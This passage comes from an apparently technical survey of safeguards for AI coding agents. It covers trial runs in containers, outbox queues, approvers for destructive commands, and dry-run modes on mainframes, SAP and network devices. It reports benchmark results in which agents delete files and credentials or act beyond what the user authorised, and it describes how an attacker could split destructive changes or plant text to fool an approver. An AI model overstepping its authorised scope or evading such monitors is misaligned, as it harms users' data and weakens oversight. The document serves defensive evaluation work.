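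The third check allows for harmless variation. The reported duration of a test run differs every time, so TomasuLLM removes it, along with process numbers and temporary paths, before computing the checksum. It keeps the names of the failed tests, the types of error and the exit code.

All four checks assume that a command's output and effects depend only on what it read, and that the trace recorded everything it read. TomasuLLM traces cautiously, counting a path as a dependency even if the command failed to open it. It does not reuse a result that might depend on the clock, a random number or another input it cannot capture.

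The trace also covers only the command's own processes. A test might send a request to a web server that still has the old code in memory after the files on disk have changed. TomasuLLM handles this case by recording which version of the code the server loaded at its last restart. It has no such record for remote services or the internal state of a database server, so it runs commands that depend on them normally.

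Yu and colleagues audited 4,010 commit checks, a sample of one call in ten from 18 long programming tasks, and found no case in which TomasuLLM accepted an invalid result. About 98% of test runs passed the checks, and TomasuLLM ran the rest again. They then planted 20 hidden dependencies, including stale files, clock readings and network requests, and TomasuLLM reused none of the affected results. They chose the 20 cases themselves, so other kinds of dependency might still get through. The audit also measured whether the early results were valid, not whether their effects were safe, and a deletion of the wrong directory can pass all four checks.

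### Four ways to treat a network request

A rollback can't cancel a request that has already left the machine, so the harness needs a rule for handling each request during the trial run. That rule also affects how much the approver can learn from the run.

| Treatment | What the command receives | What the approver sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the network | An error | The attempted connection and the files read before it | The command may stop early, which hides its later effects |
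| Answer with a placeholder | An invented or recorded reply | The full request and what the command does next | The real service might reply differently |
| Check each request during the run | The real reply, if the request passes | The request and everything the command has done so far | The decision comes before the command's later effects |
| Queue the action in an outbox | A notice that the action is waiting | The action alongside the task's other effects | The next step may need the real reply |

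Blocking the network is the simplest option, and Codex does it by default. It prevents harm during the rehearsal but can leave the approver with little evidence. All of the connection attempts by `check-deps.py` went to port 53, which computers use to look up a server's address from its name. The script probably got no further than this lookup, so the report could not include the server it would have contacted or the data it would have sent.

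Many ordinary commands, such as package installs, also fail without a network, so Claude Code's sandbox allows requests to approved domains. Wu and colleagues argue that a harness can safely allow requests to package registries, because the downloaded files are saved inside the container and rollback deletes them.

*Flowsh* (2026), which describes a shell for AI agents, is stricter and counts every request as an external effect, even one that only fetches a page, because the web address can contain data for the server to store. It cites OpenAI agents that had permission only to read the web but wrote to a public wiki and communicated with other agents. A malicious build script could put a password into an address on an approved domain, and no rollback would remove it from the server's logs.

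A command can get further in the isolated copy if its network requests receive placeholder replies. Wu and colleagues suggest a recording proxy, a program between the command and the network that saves each request and returns a made-up reply. Suppose a script creates an order through a web service, reads the order number from the reply and writes it to a file. If the network is blocked, the script stops at the first step. If the proxy returns a plausible order number, the script continues, and the approver sees both the complete request and the change to the file.

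However, the file now contains an order number that does not exist, so the harness can't keep the rehearsed state. It has to run the script again with the real service, which brings back the problems of a second run. The real service might report that the product is out of stock, and the script would then take a path the approver never saw. Replies recorded from an earlier real session are more realistic than invented ones, but they can be out of date. CAPER marks simulated replies in its report so the approver does not mistake them for real ones.

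*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get real replies during the rehearsal. Tether runs the command in an overlay and sends its traffic through a proxy, which holds each request and records its destination and, where possible, its contents. Tether then checks the request against a policy, taking into account what the command has done so far. It either drops the request or forwards it, in which case the command gets a real reply and carries on. Tether also pauses background processes that outlive the command until it has a verdict. Flowsh likewise checks each request before it leaves and checks file changes once the command has finished.

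A request may look harmless when the proxy checks it but prove harmful because of what the command does next. Suppose a script tells a payment service to issue refunds and then deletes the local records of who was owed what. When the refund request reaches the proxy, the script has not yet deleted anything. The harness can discard the deletion later, but it cannot recall the refunds. The check also has to be fast because the command is waiting for a reply and may time out, so an automated rule suits this method better than a human reviewer.

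### Cordon's outbox

An outbox postpones the decision until the harness can check everything the task would do. *Cordon* lets later commands in the same task read the task's staged file changes, but it holds external actions, such as a Slack message, in the outbox. Each entry records the destination, the content, the earlier results it depends on, whether an authorised person has approved it, and whether Cordon has released it. Each entry also has an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request.

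The link to earlier results matters when no single step looks wrong. In the paper's main example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain an access key, summarises them, and drafts a Slack message from the summary. A filter that searches the message for the key might miss it if the agent reworded or encoded it in the summary. Cordon connects the message to the summary and the summary to the logs, so it can refuse to send the message even if it can't find the key in the text.

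Before anything becomes permanent, Cordon checks the staged files and the queued messages together. If they pass, it saves a commit manifest, which lists the file changes, deletions and external actions it is about to carry out. Cordon moves the staged files into the real workspace only if they still match the manifest. It releases the approved messages separately and records what happens to each one.

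The manifest lets Cordon recover from a crash halfway through a commit. Cordon finishes the commit if the staged files and their destinations are still consistent with the manifest, and rolls the files back if they aren't. Messages are harder to handle because Cordon may have sent one just before the crash without recording the result. Cordon resends a message only if it has evidence that the first attempt did not complete. Otherwise it keeps a record for someone to review, because a duplicate could, for example, repeat a bank transfer.

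The outbox works for actions that the harness recognises as separate tool calls. A request from inside a shell script is harder to hold back, because the script usually waits for an answer. Cordon blocks network access for shell commands by default. If a tool declares that it needs access, Cordon lets it reach allowed hosts through a proxy and logs the traffic. Those requests appear to go out during the run, before Cordon has checked the whole task.

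Cordon's developers tested it on 45 risky workflows, one for each combination of nine kinds of existing defence and five kinds of risk. The risks are writing to a sensitive file, writing to one through an innocent-looking command, sending a secret in a message, uploading data derived from a secret, and deleting a large number of files. An agent without safeguards caused the harm in all 45 workflows. Cordon stopped all 45, while adapters modelled on existing defences stopped 14 beforehand, detected 5 only afterwards and missed 26.

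The developers built the suite around the risks Cordon checks for, and they also built the adapters that stood in for its competitors. The perfect score is therefore good evidence that the checks work as intended, but weak evidence about harms the developers didn't anticipate.

Only nine of the workflows involve mass deletion. In the one the paper describes, a clean-up command deletes only files inside the folder the agent may change, but Cordon blocks it because the number of deletions exceeds a limit. An ordinary `make clean` in a large project might exceed the same limit. The suite has no harmless versions of its workflows, so it doesn't measure how often Cordon blocks harmless commands.

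A separate test gives some evidence that Cordon doesn't make the agent worse at ordinary tasks. The agent scored 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it on a subset of τ-bench, which simulates customer service. It scored 100% both ways on a subset of Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks, but tasks that easy would hardly reveal a small loss in performance.

### Tasks that need the real reply

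An outbox suits an email because the agent rarely needs the result of sending it before continuing. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) uses a holiday booking to show when an outbox doesn't work. An agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then emails a confirmation to the customer. If the harness queued the flight reservation and returned only "queued", the agent would not know whether the seat was still available. It might reserve a hotel for a trip that cannot happen, and it would have no booking reference to put in the email.

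Atomix therefore makes the three reservations immediately and gives the agent the real confirmations. It holds back only the email and returns a notice that it is queued. If the flight reservation fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations in reverse order and discards the email.

Cancelling a booking doesn't fully undo it. The hotel may charge a fee, and its staff and other customers see the room as taken until the cancellation. The real reservations are also made before the final decision, so an approver who rejects the trip can only ask for them to be cancelled.

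Mohammadi and colleagues tested the email queue in 500 trials that ended with the workflow cancelled, for reasons such as a failed tool or a timeout. Atomix sent none of the emails. In another 500 trials where the email should have gone out, it sent every one. But when the researchers deliberately misclassified the email, Atomix sent 300 of 500 unwanted messages. Somebody therefore has to classify every tool correctly, according to whether its effects can be delayed, can be cancelled afterwards, or neither.

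When Atomix holds several messages, it can only send them one at a time, so if the first goes out and the second fails permanently, the task is left half finished. Atomix records which messages were sent, but no harness can make unrelated services accept or reject their messages together unless those services support it.

Some actions can't be delayed or undone. Suppose a company's customer system permanently deletes an account and returns a final invoice, which the agent needs for its next step. A placeholder invoice would be useless, holding the call in an outbox would stop the task, and no later request could restore the account. The approver has to judge that one call before it runs. Unless the service offers a preview or a test copy, the approver has only the text of the request and whatever the harness can look up about the account.

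## Judging whether an observed change is destructive

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a folder with five files. Two are project files, two are junk (`scratch.tmp` and `.DS_Store`), and the fifth, `.env.old`, is the only copy of a production system's credentials. A careful agent told to tidy the folder deletes the junk and asks about the rest. Three of the four products in the example also deleted `.env.old`.

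A state diff would list the three deletions on three similar lines. It wouldn't show what the lost data was worth or whether the user agreed to lose it, so the approver has to find out both. Losing the third file looks disastrous, for example, but the user may have replaced those credentials last week and want the old ones gone. The harm also depends on the setting. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SABER* that resetting a database is routine in development but catastrophic in production.

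### What the user allowed

Users rarely state every limit on a task. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to delete old experiment files from a range of tickets, without saying whose. The test's answer key allows deleting only the user's own files, but the agent also proposes to delete a colleague's.

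Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code each use a language model to approve actions automatically. In a test on 128 operations tasks with gaps of this kind, these approvers let through 54% of the out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They also blocked between 10% and 37% of the permitted actions.

To find out what information would have helped, Yang and colleagues gave the recorded actions to nine models under a common procedure. The table gives the share of out-of-scope actions that these models approved:

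| What the approver received | Original request | Request with the limits stated |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the agent's tool calls | 58% | 9% |
| The same, plus the outputs of earlier tool calls | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus each target's owner, status and other attributes | 59% | 1% |

Facts about the targets helped the approver only when the request stated the limits. If the user never ruled out colleagues' files, an approver who knows that a file belongs to a colleague may still have no reason to protect it. The experiment did not include state diffs, but they also give information about targets, so they probably have the same weakness.

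Stating the limits also reduced false blocks from 25% to 9%. It changed the agents' behaviour too. In 384 new runs with the limits stated, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action. Qu and colleagues found a similar effect using pairs of prompts that differed only in a passage about what the user consented to. Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of tasks without the passage and in none with it.

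In Yang and colleagues' test, the added limits were complete because they came from the answer key. A real user would forget some. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor any tool output, so the approver could only have guessed. In such cases the harness should ask the user.

An approver may rate an action as poorly authorised and still approve it. In one run where the limits were stated, Codex's approver rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk, but approved 16 of them. For 15 of the 16 approvals, its reasons mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small.

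### Fixed limits

The simplest approver is a rule, such as a maximum number of deletions or a list of protected paths. A rule takes almost no compute to run and always produces the same result for the same change, but good rules are hard to write.

SABER, a benchmark by Hu and colleagues, scores agents partly with such rules, and Wu and colleagues found that some of them raised false alarms. The rule for mass deletion flagged any deletion whose target contained `/home/user/` or ended in a slash, so it caught an agent that deleted just two files. Wu and colleagues narrowed it to recursive deletions of important directories and deletions with wildcards, and made an exception for caches. Another rule counted every database deletion as destructive, so they exempted statements with a meaningful `WHERE` clause, such as those that remove expired rows. These and other corrections lowered the measured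 harm rate of an agent without an approver from 22.9% to 19.7%.

The corrections have flaws too. The statement that deleted all 50,000 customers in the earlier example had a `WHERE` clause that looked meaningful, so it might pass the corrected rule. A limit on the number of rows actually deleted would stop it. A protected-path rule against changing anything in `src/` would protect source code from a faulty deployment script, but it would also block a code formatter, which has to rewrite those files.

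A rule can be much stricter if somebody specifies the correct result in advance. EffectMatch, the system in *Beyond Approved Actions*, compares the set of approved changes, A, with the set of observed changes, E, and counts repeated changes separately. It has three possible results:

- exact, if the observation is complete and E = A;
- diverged, if the observation is complete and E ≠ A;
- indeterminate, if the system cannot establish that it observed everything.

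Only an exact match counts as success. The third result prevents the system from treating a gap in its coverage as evidence that nothing happened. In one test, the researchers wrote down the correct outcomes of twelve business tasks before running them. EffectMatch then accepted every clean run and rejected all 39 combinations of task and planted fault, each tried three times.

This works for marking an invoice as paid, which should make one change to one row. But someone who asks an agent to clean up a project usually can't list the right deletions, and choosing them may be part of what they want the agent to do.

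### The agent that made the change

An agent that sees a diff of its own command can undo a mistake before anyone else gets involved. Zhong and colleagues tested this with YoloFS, their staging filesystem, on 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In each task, the user asked for something ordinary, such as running a linter (a program that checks code for errors), but the command also deleted or overwrote files. The harmful code was in a readable script, reached through a Makefile, at the end of a chain of scripts, or in a compiled program. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made them easy to inspect.

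Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the other task, it decompiled the program and asked the user before running it. With YoloFS, it received a list of changed files after each command but no instruction to look for damage, and it undid the harmful changes in 8 tasks. For example, after the linter deleted two files, it reasoned that "this seems unusual for a linting tool" and restored the previous snapshot.

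In the other three, Claude Code noticed the changes and accepted them as normal. A deployment script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted `src/`, which the agent took to be part of deploying. An installation script replaced the project's settings with production defaults, and a tool for checking settings overwrote them. All three changes stayed in YoloFS's staging area, where a user could still have rejected them. No person took part in the test, so it does not show whether a user would have.

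The agent judged well when the damage was unrelated to the task and badly when the two were plausibly connected. Wu and colleagues later ran a larger test of the same idea, using a different model on 102 tasks. Three of the 66 tasks in which the agent undid something ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 in which it undid nothing.

### A person

People can be poor judges of whether a command is dangerous, even though they know what they asked for and what their files are worth. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task with Claude Code. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Claude Code's automatic approver, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

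The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were working in an unfamiliar test environment where they had nothing to lose, so they might have been more careful with their own files. The result also suited Anthropic, which was about to make auto mode the default.

They also saw only the command, so the study does not show how well people judge a diff. In ordinary use, Claude Code's users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, which suggests that people pay more attention to a few larger decisions than to many small ones. Reviewing all staged changes once, at the end of a session, may be more like reviewing a plan than answering a permission request, though a long diff could tire the reviewer as much as a series of requests would.

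### A separate model that reads only the text

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an approver that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the approver to a bad decision. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the approver blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted.

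Other tests of auto mode produced very different error rates, mainly because the actions were harmful for different reasons:

| Test | Why the actions were harmful | What got through |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1,053 prompts | The command was clearly dangerous | 11% of commands |
| Anthropic, 52 real cases | The agent exceeded what the user wanted | 17% of actions |
| Yang and colleagues, 24 actions | The action broke a limit, usually one the user had not stated | 54% of actions |
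| Wu and colleagues, 102 tasks | The harm was inside a program that the command ran | 62.7% of tasks ended in harm |

The tests also used different versions of the product, and Wu and colleagues ran the approver on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

Anthropic examined the 17% and found that in most cases the approver had recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the approver would take this as permission to overwrite the shared history. A diff would not correct that kind of error, but it could help the approver spot hidden harm, and Anthropic has begun to add such evidence. Before a command like `git reset --hard`, the approver now sees the repository's current status and can tell whether uncommitted work would be lost.

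### The CAPER experiment

CAPER does a trial run of each shell command in a container and gives its approver a report of the observed effects. Wu and colleagues compared it with six existing systems on two sets of tasks. The agent in nearly all runs was the language model GLM-5.3-Flash, and CAPER's approver was GPT-5.6 Luna.

The first set was the 682 tasks in SABER that need only a shell. Each gives the agent a software project and a reasonable request that can go wrong. In 275 tasks, a file or a tool's output contains malicious instructions. In 174, nobody is attacking, but the agent can choose a dangerous shortcut, such as resetting an entire database when a small change would do. In the other 233, the project contains a warning that makes the request unsafe to carry out directly. In Hu and colleagues' own tests of 13 models, the last kind was the hardest, with harm in 82.5% of the runs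 that counted.

SABER covers eight kinds of harm, including leaked secrets and weakened security, and two of the eight concern destruction. "Data destruction" is the loss, corruption or broad reset of databases, records and user content, and "filesystem destruction" covers harmful operations on files and directories. Rules detect most of the harm, and a language model then checks for cases the rules missed. The model can add violations but cannot overrule those the rules found.

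Wu and colleagues built the second set, YoloFS-Ext, from 13 of the small projects made for testing YoloFS. In each task, the user asks the agent to run a tool that does the requested job but also deletes a file the user did not mention or overwrites it with a stub. They packaged the tool as a script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. This produced 102 dangerous tasks, half with a deletion and half with an overwrite.

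Every dangerous task has a safe counterpart with the same files, request and command but different tool code. In the safe version, the tool does only the requested job, so blocking the command is always a false positive.

Four of the six existing systems run outside Claude Code and judge text. CARE applies rules to the command and consults a model when the rules don't decide the case. TS-Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard are models trained to spot unsafe requests or actions. The fifth system, auto mode, judges text inside Claude Code. The sixth, YoloFS, shows the agent its changes but blocks nothing. Wu and colleagues also ran CAPER inside Claude Code in place of auto mode.

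| System | SABER: harmed | SABER: completed safely | Hidden harm: harmed | Hidden harm: completed safely | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approver | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| CARE | 15.0% | 47.9% | 69.6% | 15.7% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 44.7% | 94.1% | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18.6% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 18.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 16.0% | 52.1% | 67.6% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
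| YoloFS | 21.2% | 54.1% | 35.3% | 22.5% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| CAPER in Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% | 6.9% | 40.2% | 2.0% |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

On the hidden-harm tasks, CAPER blocked 84.3% of the harmful commands and only one of their 102 harmless twins. Text-based approvers mostly allowed both. Qwen3Guard, for instance, had no false blocks because it blocked nothing. *CARE* (2026) reports good overall accuracy on its developers' own test set, with only 0.91% of harmless commands blocked, but its rules have nothing to match in a command like `./tool`.

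TS-Guard did worse than having no approver. It blocked 38.9% of all commands in these tasks, but blocked the harmful command in only 8.8% of the dangerous tasks. Without an approver, the agent sometimes avoided the harm by itself, and TS-Guard may have blocked the commands the agent would have used to inspect the tool first.

The fairest comparison is between auto mode and CAPER inside Claude Code, because both used the same harness, agent and approver model. CAPER reduced harm from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden-harm tasks, and from 14.8% to 10.0% on SABER.

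### Predicted and observed effects

Wu and colleagues then varied what CAPER's approver received on the hidden-harm tasks:

| What the approver received | Tasks harmed | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The full conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects without content diffs | 13.7% | 2.9% |
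| The same, plus observed effects with content diffs (CAPER) | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The command and observed effects, without the conversation | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The predictions came from GPT-5.6 Luna, which read the command and followed references to other files up to three levels deep. They reduced harm slightly more than observation did, with 4 harmed tasks against 8. But the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins because the predictions left it unsure, whereas running the command removed that uncertainty in nearly every case. Luna could not read compiled programs, and the approver blocked every twin of that kind. It also blocked 46.2% of the twins that were plain scripts, which Luna could read.

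Content diffs, which show the changed lines in small text files, helped only with overwrites. Without them, harmful overwrites rose from 3 to 10, while harmful deletions went from 5 to 4. A deletion is obvious from a list of paths, but an overwrite shows up only as a change in file size. Overwriting was also the most common harm in the public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, so a harness that lists only paths would give the approver poor evidence about a frequent problem.

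A weaker model benefited less. When given the observed effects, it blocked 4.9% of the twins instead of 53.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The evidence apparently made it less likely to block actions in general, without making it much better at recognising damage.

Surprisingly, the approver did best without the conversation (last row of the table), letting through one harmful task instead of eight. Each task was run only once, so this could partly be chance, but other work is consistent with it. Anthropic found that its approver missed more when it also read the agent's messages and the tools' output. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) compared judges that read the record of an agent's actions with judges that inspected the resulting state. The two kinds missed different cases. A single judge with access to both the record and the state did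 not combine their strengths, because a judge that has an account of what happened "stops going to look". The paper recommends running two separate judges and combining their findings.

*InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage servers, also found that action records and checks of the final state reveal different risks. In one case, an agent wiped a database node to make it rejoin its group. If the node then copied its data back from the others, comparing the states before and after might show no data loss, even though the group temporarily had one fewer copy.

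An approver still needs the user's request. Wu and colleagues' tasks never include a user who wants the damaged file gone, so leaving out the conversation did no harm there. When Anthropic tried an approver that saw only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. A sensible design might give the approver the user's messages and the observed effects, but not the agent's explanations.

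### The deployment tool and the migration

Two of Wu and colleagues' cases, both mentioned earlier, show how an approver judges a change. The first is the compiled deployment tool that also overwrites `src/app.js`. The agent inspected the file type, read a script called `deploy.sh`, and ran the tool, and auto mode allowed every step.

CAPER's report listed the new files the user had asked for in `staging/` and an unrequested change to `src/app.js`. Some deployment tools write a version number into the source, so an edit there can be harmless, but the diff showed a line of code replaced by `// removed`, which no deployment needs. The approver blocked the command because it overwrote a source file "beyond deployment scope". The agent then read `deploy.sh` and completed the task without the tool by copying the files to the staging folder with `cp`.

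In the second case, where `make migrate` also dropped three tables, the approver reached the right answer by weaker reasoning. It inferred data loss from the smaller database file and the lack of a backup.

But migrations often remove data on purpose. If the user had asked for one that dropped three obsolete tables, the file could have shrunk by the same amount, and blocking it would have been a mistake. A migration that dropped a table of customers and added a large index might not have changed the file's size. Comparing tables and row counts, as described earlier, would help with both problems. An approver who had the names of the three tables could check whether the request or the migration script mentioned them, and ask the user if neither did.

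### Where CAPER's lead comes from

The hidden-harm tasks test an approver's ability to see damage more than its ability to judge difficult cases. To check the labels, Wu and colleagues gave two models each tool's complete code and all the file changes. Both models classified every task correctly in all 1,224 attempts. The researchers had also left out 39 possible tasks in which the tool copied files and then deleted the originals, because a copy survived and the user had asked for the files to be moved. The deployment script that fooled Claude Code in the YoloFS test worked in much the same way.

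SABER has more cases that depend on context, and there CAPER is not the best system at preventing destruction. The counts in this table follow from the percentages that Wu and colleagues published, which cover the roughly 580 tasks with a verdict for every system:

| Kind of harm in SABER | Tasks | No approver | CARE | Auto mode | CAPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File-system destruction | 47 | 7 (14.9%) | 4 (8.5%) | 7 (14.9%) | 5 (10.6%) |
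| Data destruction | 77 | 21 (27.3%) | 14 (18.2%) | 10 (13.0%) | 11 (14.3%) |
| The other six kinds | 456 | 86 (18.9%) | 69 (15.1%) | 69 (15.1%) | 23 (5.0%) |

In the two destruction categories combined, CAPER left 16 tasks harmed, auto mode 17 and CARE 18. These differences are far too small to be meaningful. CAPER's overall lead comes from the other categories, such as leaked secrets, where it left 4 tasks harmed and the other two left 17 each. In code tampering, CAPER left 3 tasks harmed, compared with 19 for CARE and 20 for auto mode. That category covers unsafe changes to source code and build scripts, so it may include some destructive overwrites.

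This is probably because many of SABER's destructive commands are obviously destructive, such as a broad deletion or a database reset. A text-based approver can recognise these too, and the hard part is deciding whether the situation allows them. Observing effects helps most when the harm isn't clear from the command itself.

CAPER also reduced the share of SABER tasks completed safely, from 57.4% without an approver to 48.6%, while the share that the agent declined or paused before any harm rose from 9.1% to 19.1%. It blocked 23.7% of all commands, and at least one command in 78.8% of tasks. SABER has no safe twins, so nobody knows how many of those blocks were false. The 1.0% figure applies only to the hidden-harm tasks, where the safe commands left the content of every existing file intact apart from build products.

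The comparison puts YoloFS at a disadvantage. Wu and colleagues reimplemented the part of it that the agent sees and scored the staged files before the user's review. YoloFS relies on that review to catch what the agent accepts, so a user could still have discarded some of the damage counted in the 35.3%. They explain its high harm rate on SABER by noting that a credential can't be recalled once sent. But YoloFS had fewer information leaks than the agent without an approver (23.9% against 27.2%) and far more file-system destruction (27.7% against 14.9%), which staging can reverse. It also ran in Claude Code, while the agent without an approver used a simpler harness.

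Each system ran each task once, so small differences between systems could change on a second run. Wu and colleagues also corrected SABER's scoring rules themselves, but CAPER had the lowest overall harm under the original rules too, at 9.0%, compared with 16.0% for auto mode.

Neither set of tasks includes an attacker who knows how CAPER works. Such an attacker could put text into a file so that the effects report might show it to the approver, or split a destructive change into several commands that each look harmless. A diff of the whole session, like the one YoloFS shows the user at the end, might expose the split change. But CAPER deletes its snapshot after every approved command, so it could undo the damage only if it also kept a snapshot from the start of the session.

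## Legacy systems and internal tools that offer no preview or undo

CAPER can rehearse a command because everything the agent works on fits in one container. A company's older software rarely fits in one, because a single program may write to a database on one machine and to files on another, then call a third-party service.

`custsync` is an invented example of such a program. A parts wholesaler has run it every night since 2006, and nobody has the source code. It reads `current.txt`, a list of current customers on a file share, and adds and deletes customers in an old database to match the list. It then writes a new `active.csv` to the share for the billing department. Finally, it calls a service run by a partner delivery company to open accounts for new customers and close those of deleted ones.

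One afternoon, a user asks an agent why a new customer is missing from the billing file, and the agent proposes again running `custsync`, the same command that runs safely every night. But another program is still writing `current.txt`, which so far contains only 300 of the 12,000 customers in the database. The run would delete the other 11,700, replace `active.csv` with a list of 300, and send the partner a request to close 11,700 accounts.

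### Three questions and four outcomes

An administrator choosing a safeguard needs to know where the program stores its state, whether that state can be copied, and whether the program will run against the copy.

Old manuals often omit some of the places where a program stores its state. Tracing the system calls and network connections of an ordinary nightly run is more reliable, though it misses anything the program does only at the end of the month. For `custsync`, a trace would show the database, the share, the partner's service and a small file on `custsync`'s own server that records when it last ran. The program adds only customers whose entries are newer than that time. If somebody restores the database after a bad run but forgets to restore this file, the next run will skip the customers that the bad run had added.

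The wholesaler can copy everything except the partner's records. If `custsync` reads its server addresses from a settings file, the administrator can easily edit the file to point to the copies. If the binary contains a fixed server name, the administrator can run it on a separate network where that name resolves to the copy. A licence tied to one physical machine may prevent this.

The answers can differ for each place the program changes, so the procedure treats each one separately:

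```
For each place the program changes:

1. Does the program have a test mode that reports changes there,
   and has that mode passed a test on disposable state?
      yes: use the native test mode

2. Can someone copy the state, and will the program use the copy?
      yes: rehearse on a clone

3. Can a lower layer record the change and restore the old state,
   and can everyone else wait until someone has checked the result?
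      yes: run the program and observe from below

4. Otherwise:
      require a person's approval, and keep a backup
      that the program cannot reach
```

Rehearsal comes before observation from below because it leaves the real data unchanged until the approver has decided. `custsync` has no test mode. The wholesaler can use a clone to rehearse the tool's changes to the database, the share and the small file, but the tool's calls to the partner need a person's approval.

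### What native test modes check

Some old systems have a test mode, but it may check only whether the system would accept a request, not what the request would change.

On IBM mainframes, each batch job comes with statements in job control language (JCL), which name the programs to run and the data sets (roughly, files) they use. With `TYPRUN=SCAN`, the system checks these statements without running the job. According to IBM's *z/OS MVS JCL Reference* (2014), the scan checks for misspelt keywords, invalid characters, unbalanced parentheses and some misplaced parameters. It does not detect parameters that are inappropriate together, and it checks only some of what is to the right of an equals sign. In IBM's example, a data set name passes the scan even though one part has 12 characters, four over the limit. A job that deletes the customer file will also pass if its statements contain none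 of the errors the scan checks for.

A more thorough test can delete data. IBM's *z/OS MVS JCL User's Guide* suggests replacing the job's real program with `IEFBR14`, which does nothing and reports success. The system still checks the syntax, allocates disk space and carries out each data set's "disposition", the instruction to keep or delete it afterwards. In an example from IBM (2010), `DISP=(OLD,DELETE)` makes the system delete an existing data set although the program does nothing. IBM's *Reusable JCL collection* uses `IEFBR14` in its sample job for deleting a data set. An agent that treated this method as a dry run could therefore delete real data.

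`TYPRUN=HOLD` is more useful to an approver because it keeps the job waiting until an operator releases it. That leaves time for a review but provides no evidence of the job's effects.

SAP's business software has a test mode that checks more than syntax. Other programs call SAP through interfaces known as BAPIs, which perform business operations such as creating a sales order. SAP's *TestRun Parameters* explains that a BAPI with the `TestRun` parameter set should carry out all the necessary checks and return its messages without updating the database. These messages can show an approver that SAP would reject an order, but they don't list the records that a valid order would change. SAP requires the parameter only in BAPIs that exchange data between distributed systems. A call that leaves it empty makes a real change, so a harness has to set it for every test call.

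The test run can also skip a company's own code. SAP's customers can add routines, called user exits, that run at certain points in a standard operation. According to an SAP support note, a test run of one common BAPI for creating sales orders does not call two of the exits that run when the order is saved. If a company has used one of them to overwrite a record in another table, the test run will not show the change. This custom code is also the least likely to have been in a model's training data.

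### Candidate configurations on network devices

Routers and switches often have better support for review, because a mistake can cut off the administrator who has to fix it. On Juniper's devices, edits go into a candidate configuration and do not affect the network until someone commits them. Juniper's *Use Junos PyEZ to Compare the Candidate Configuration* shows how a program can print the differences between the candidate and active configurations before committing. Its sample code commits immediately after printing, so a harness has to add an approval step between the two.

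Juniper's *Commit the Configuration* describes two further commands. `commit check` looks for errors in the configuration without activating it. `commit confirmed` activates the configuration and restores the previous one after 10 minutes unless someone confirms the change. If an agent removes a company's only route to the internet, the check may find nothing wrong, since the configuration is still valid. The diff shows one deleted line, which an approver who knows the network might recognise. With `commit confirmed`, the outage reveals the mistake, but the company is offline for up to 10 minutes.

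An agent can cancel the timed reversal by accident, because Juniper accepts either `commit` or `commit check` as the confirmation. If the agent runs `commit check` during the 10 minutes, perhaps to check the configuration, it makes the change permanent. The harness should therefore block both commands until the approver has decided.

The approver also has to know whose changes the commit includes. By default, everyone who edits a Juniper device shares one candidate, and a commit activates all their changes. A private or exclusive session avoids this. Arista switches give each session its own copy of the configuration, but *Configuration Sessions Overview* warns that a commit replaces the whole running configuration. If a colleague fixes a fault while the agent's session is waiting for approval, the commit removes the fix.

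Several vendors offer timed reversal, with different rules. Srinivas describes Arista's version, which needs a second commit to keep the change. Nokia also restores the old configuration if the session that made the change closes early, unless the request included the `persist` option. This is useful when the harness crashes. *RFC 6241 NETCONF Protocol* (Enns, 2011) defines a common standard for configuring network devices. By default, the device tests an edit and applies it if it finds no errors, while the `test-only` option tests the edit without applying it. Candidate configurations, confirmed commits and validation are all optional features, so a harness has to read the list of supported features that the device sends at the start of each session.

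Even a real diff can be wrong. In an example from Bernat's *Broken commit diff on Cisco IOS XR*, an engineer reset three interfaces on a Cisco router. The diff left out the third, although the commit would have removed its description and its membership of a group of links. In another example, the diff omitted some or all of the deleted lines for most of the neighbouring routers being removed. Cisco has fixed these faults in later releases. For older ones, Bernat recommends building the diff from the full text of the running and candidate configurations, which the router displays correctly.

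### Observation from the layer below

`custsync` has no preview or undo, but all its changes pass through a database, a file server or a network, and each of these can record them without modifications to the program.

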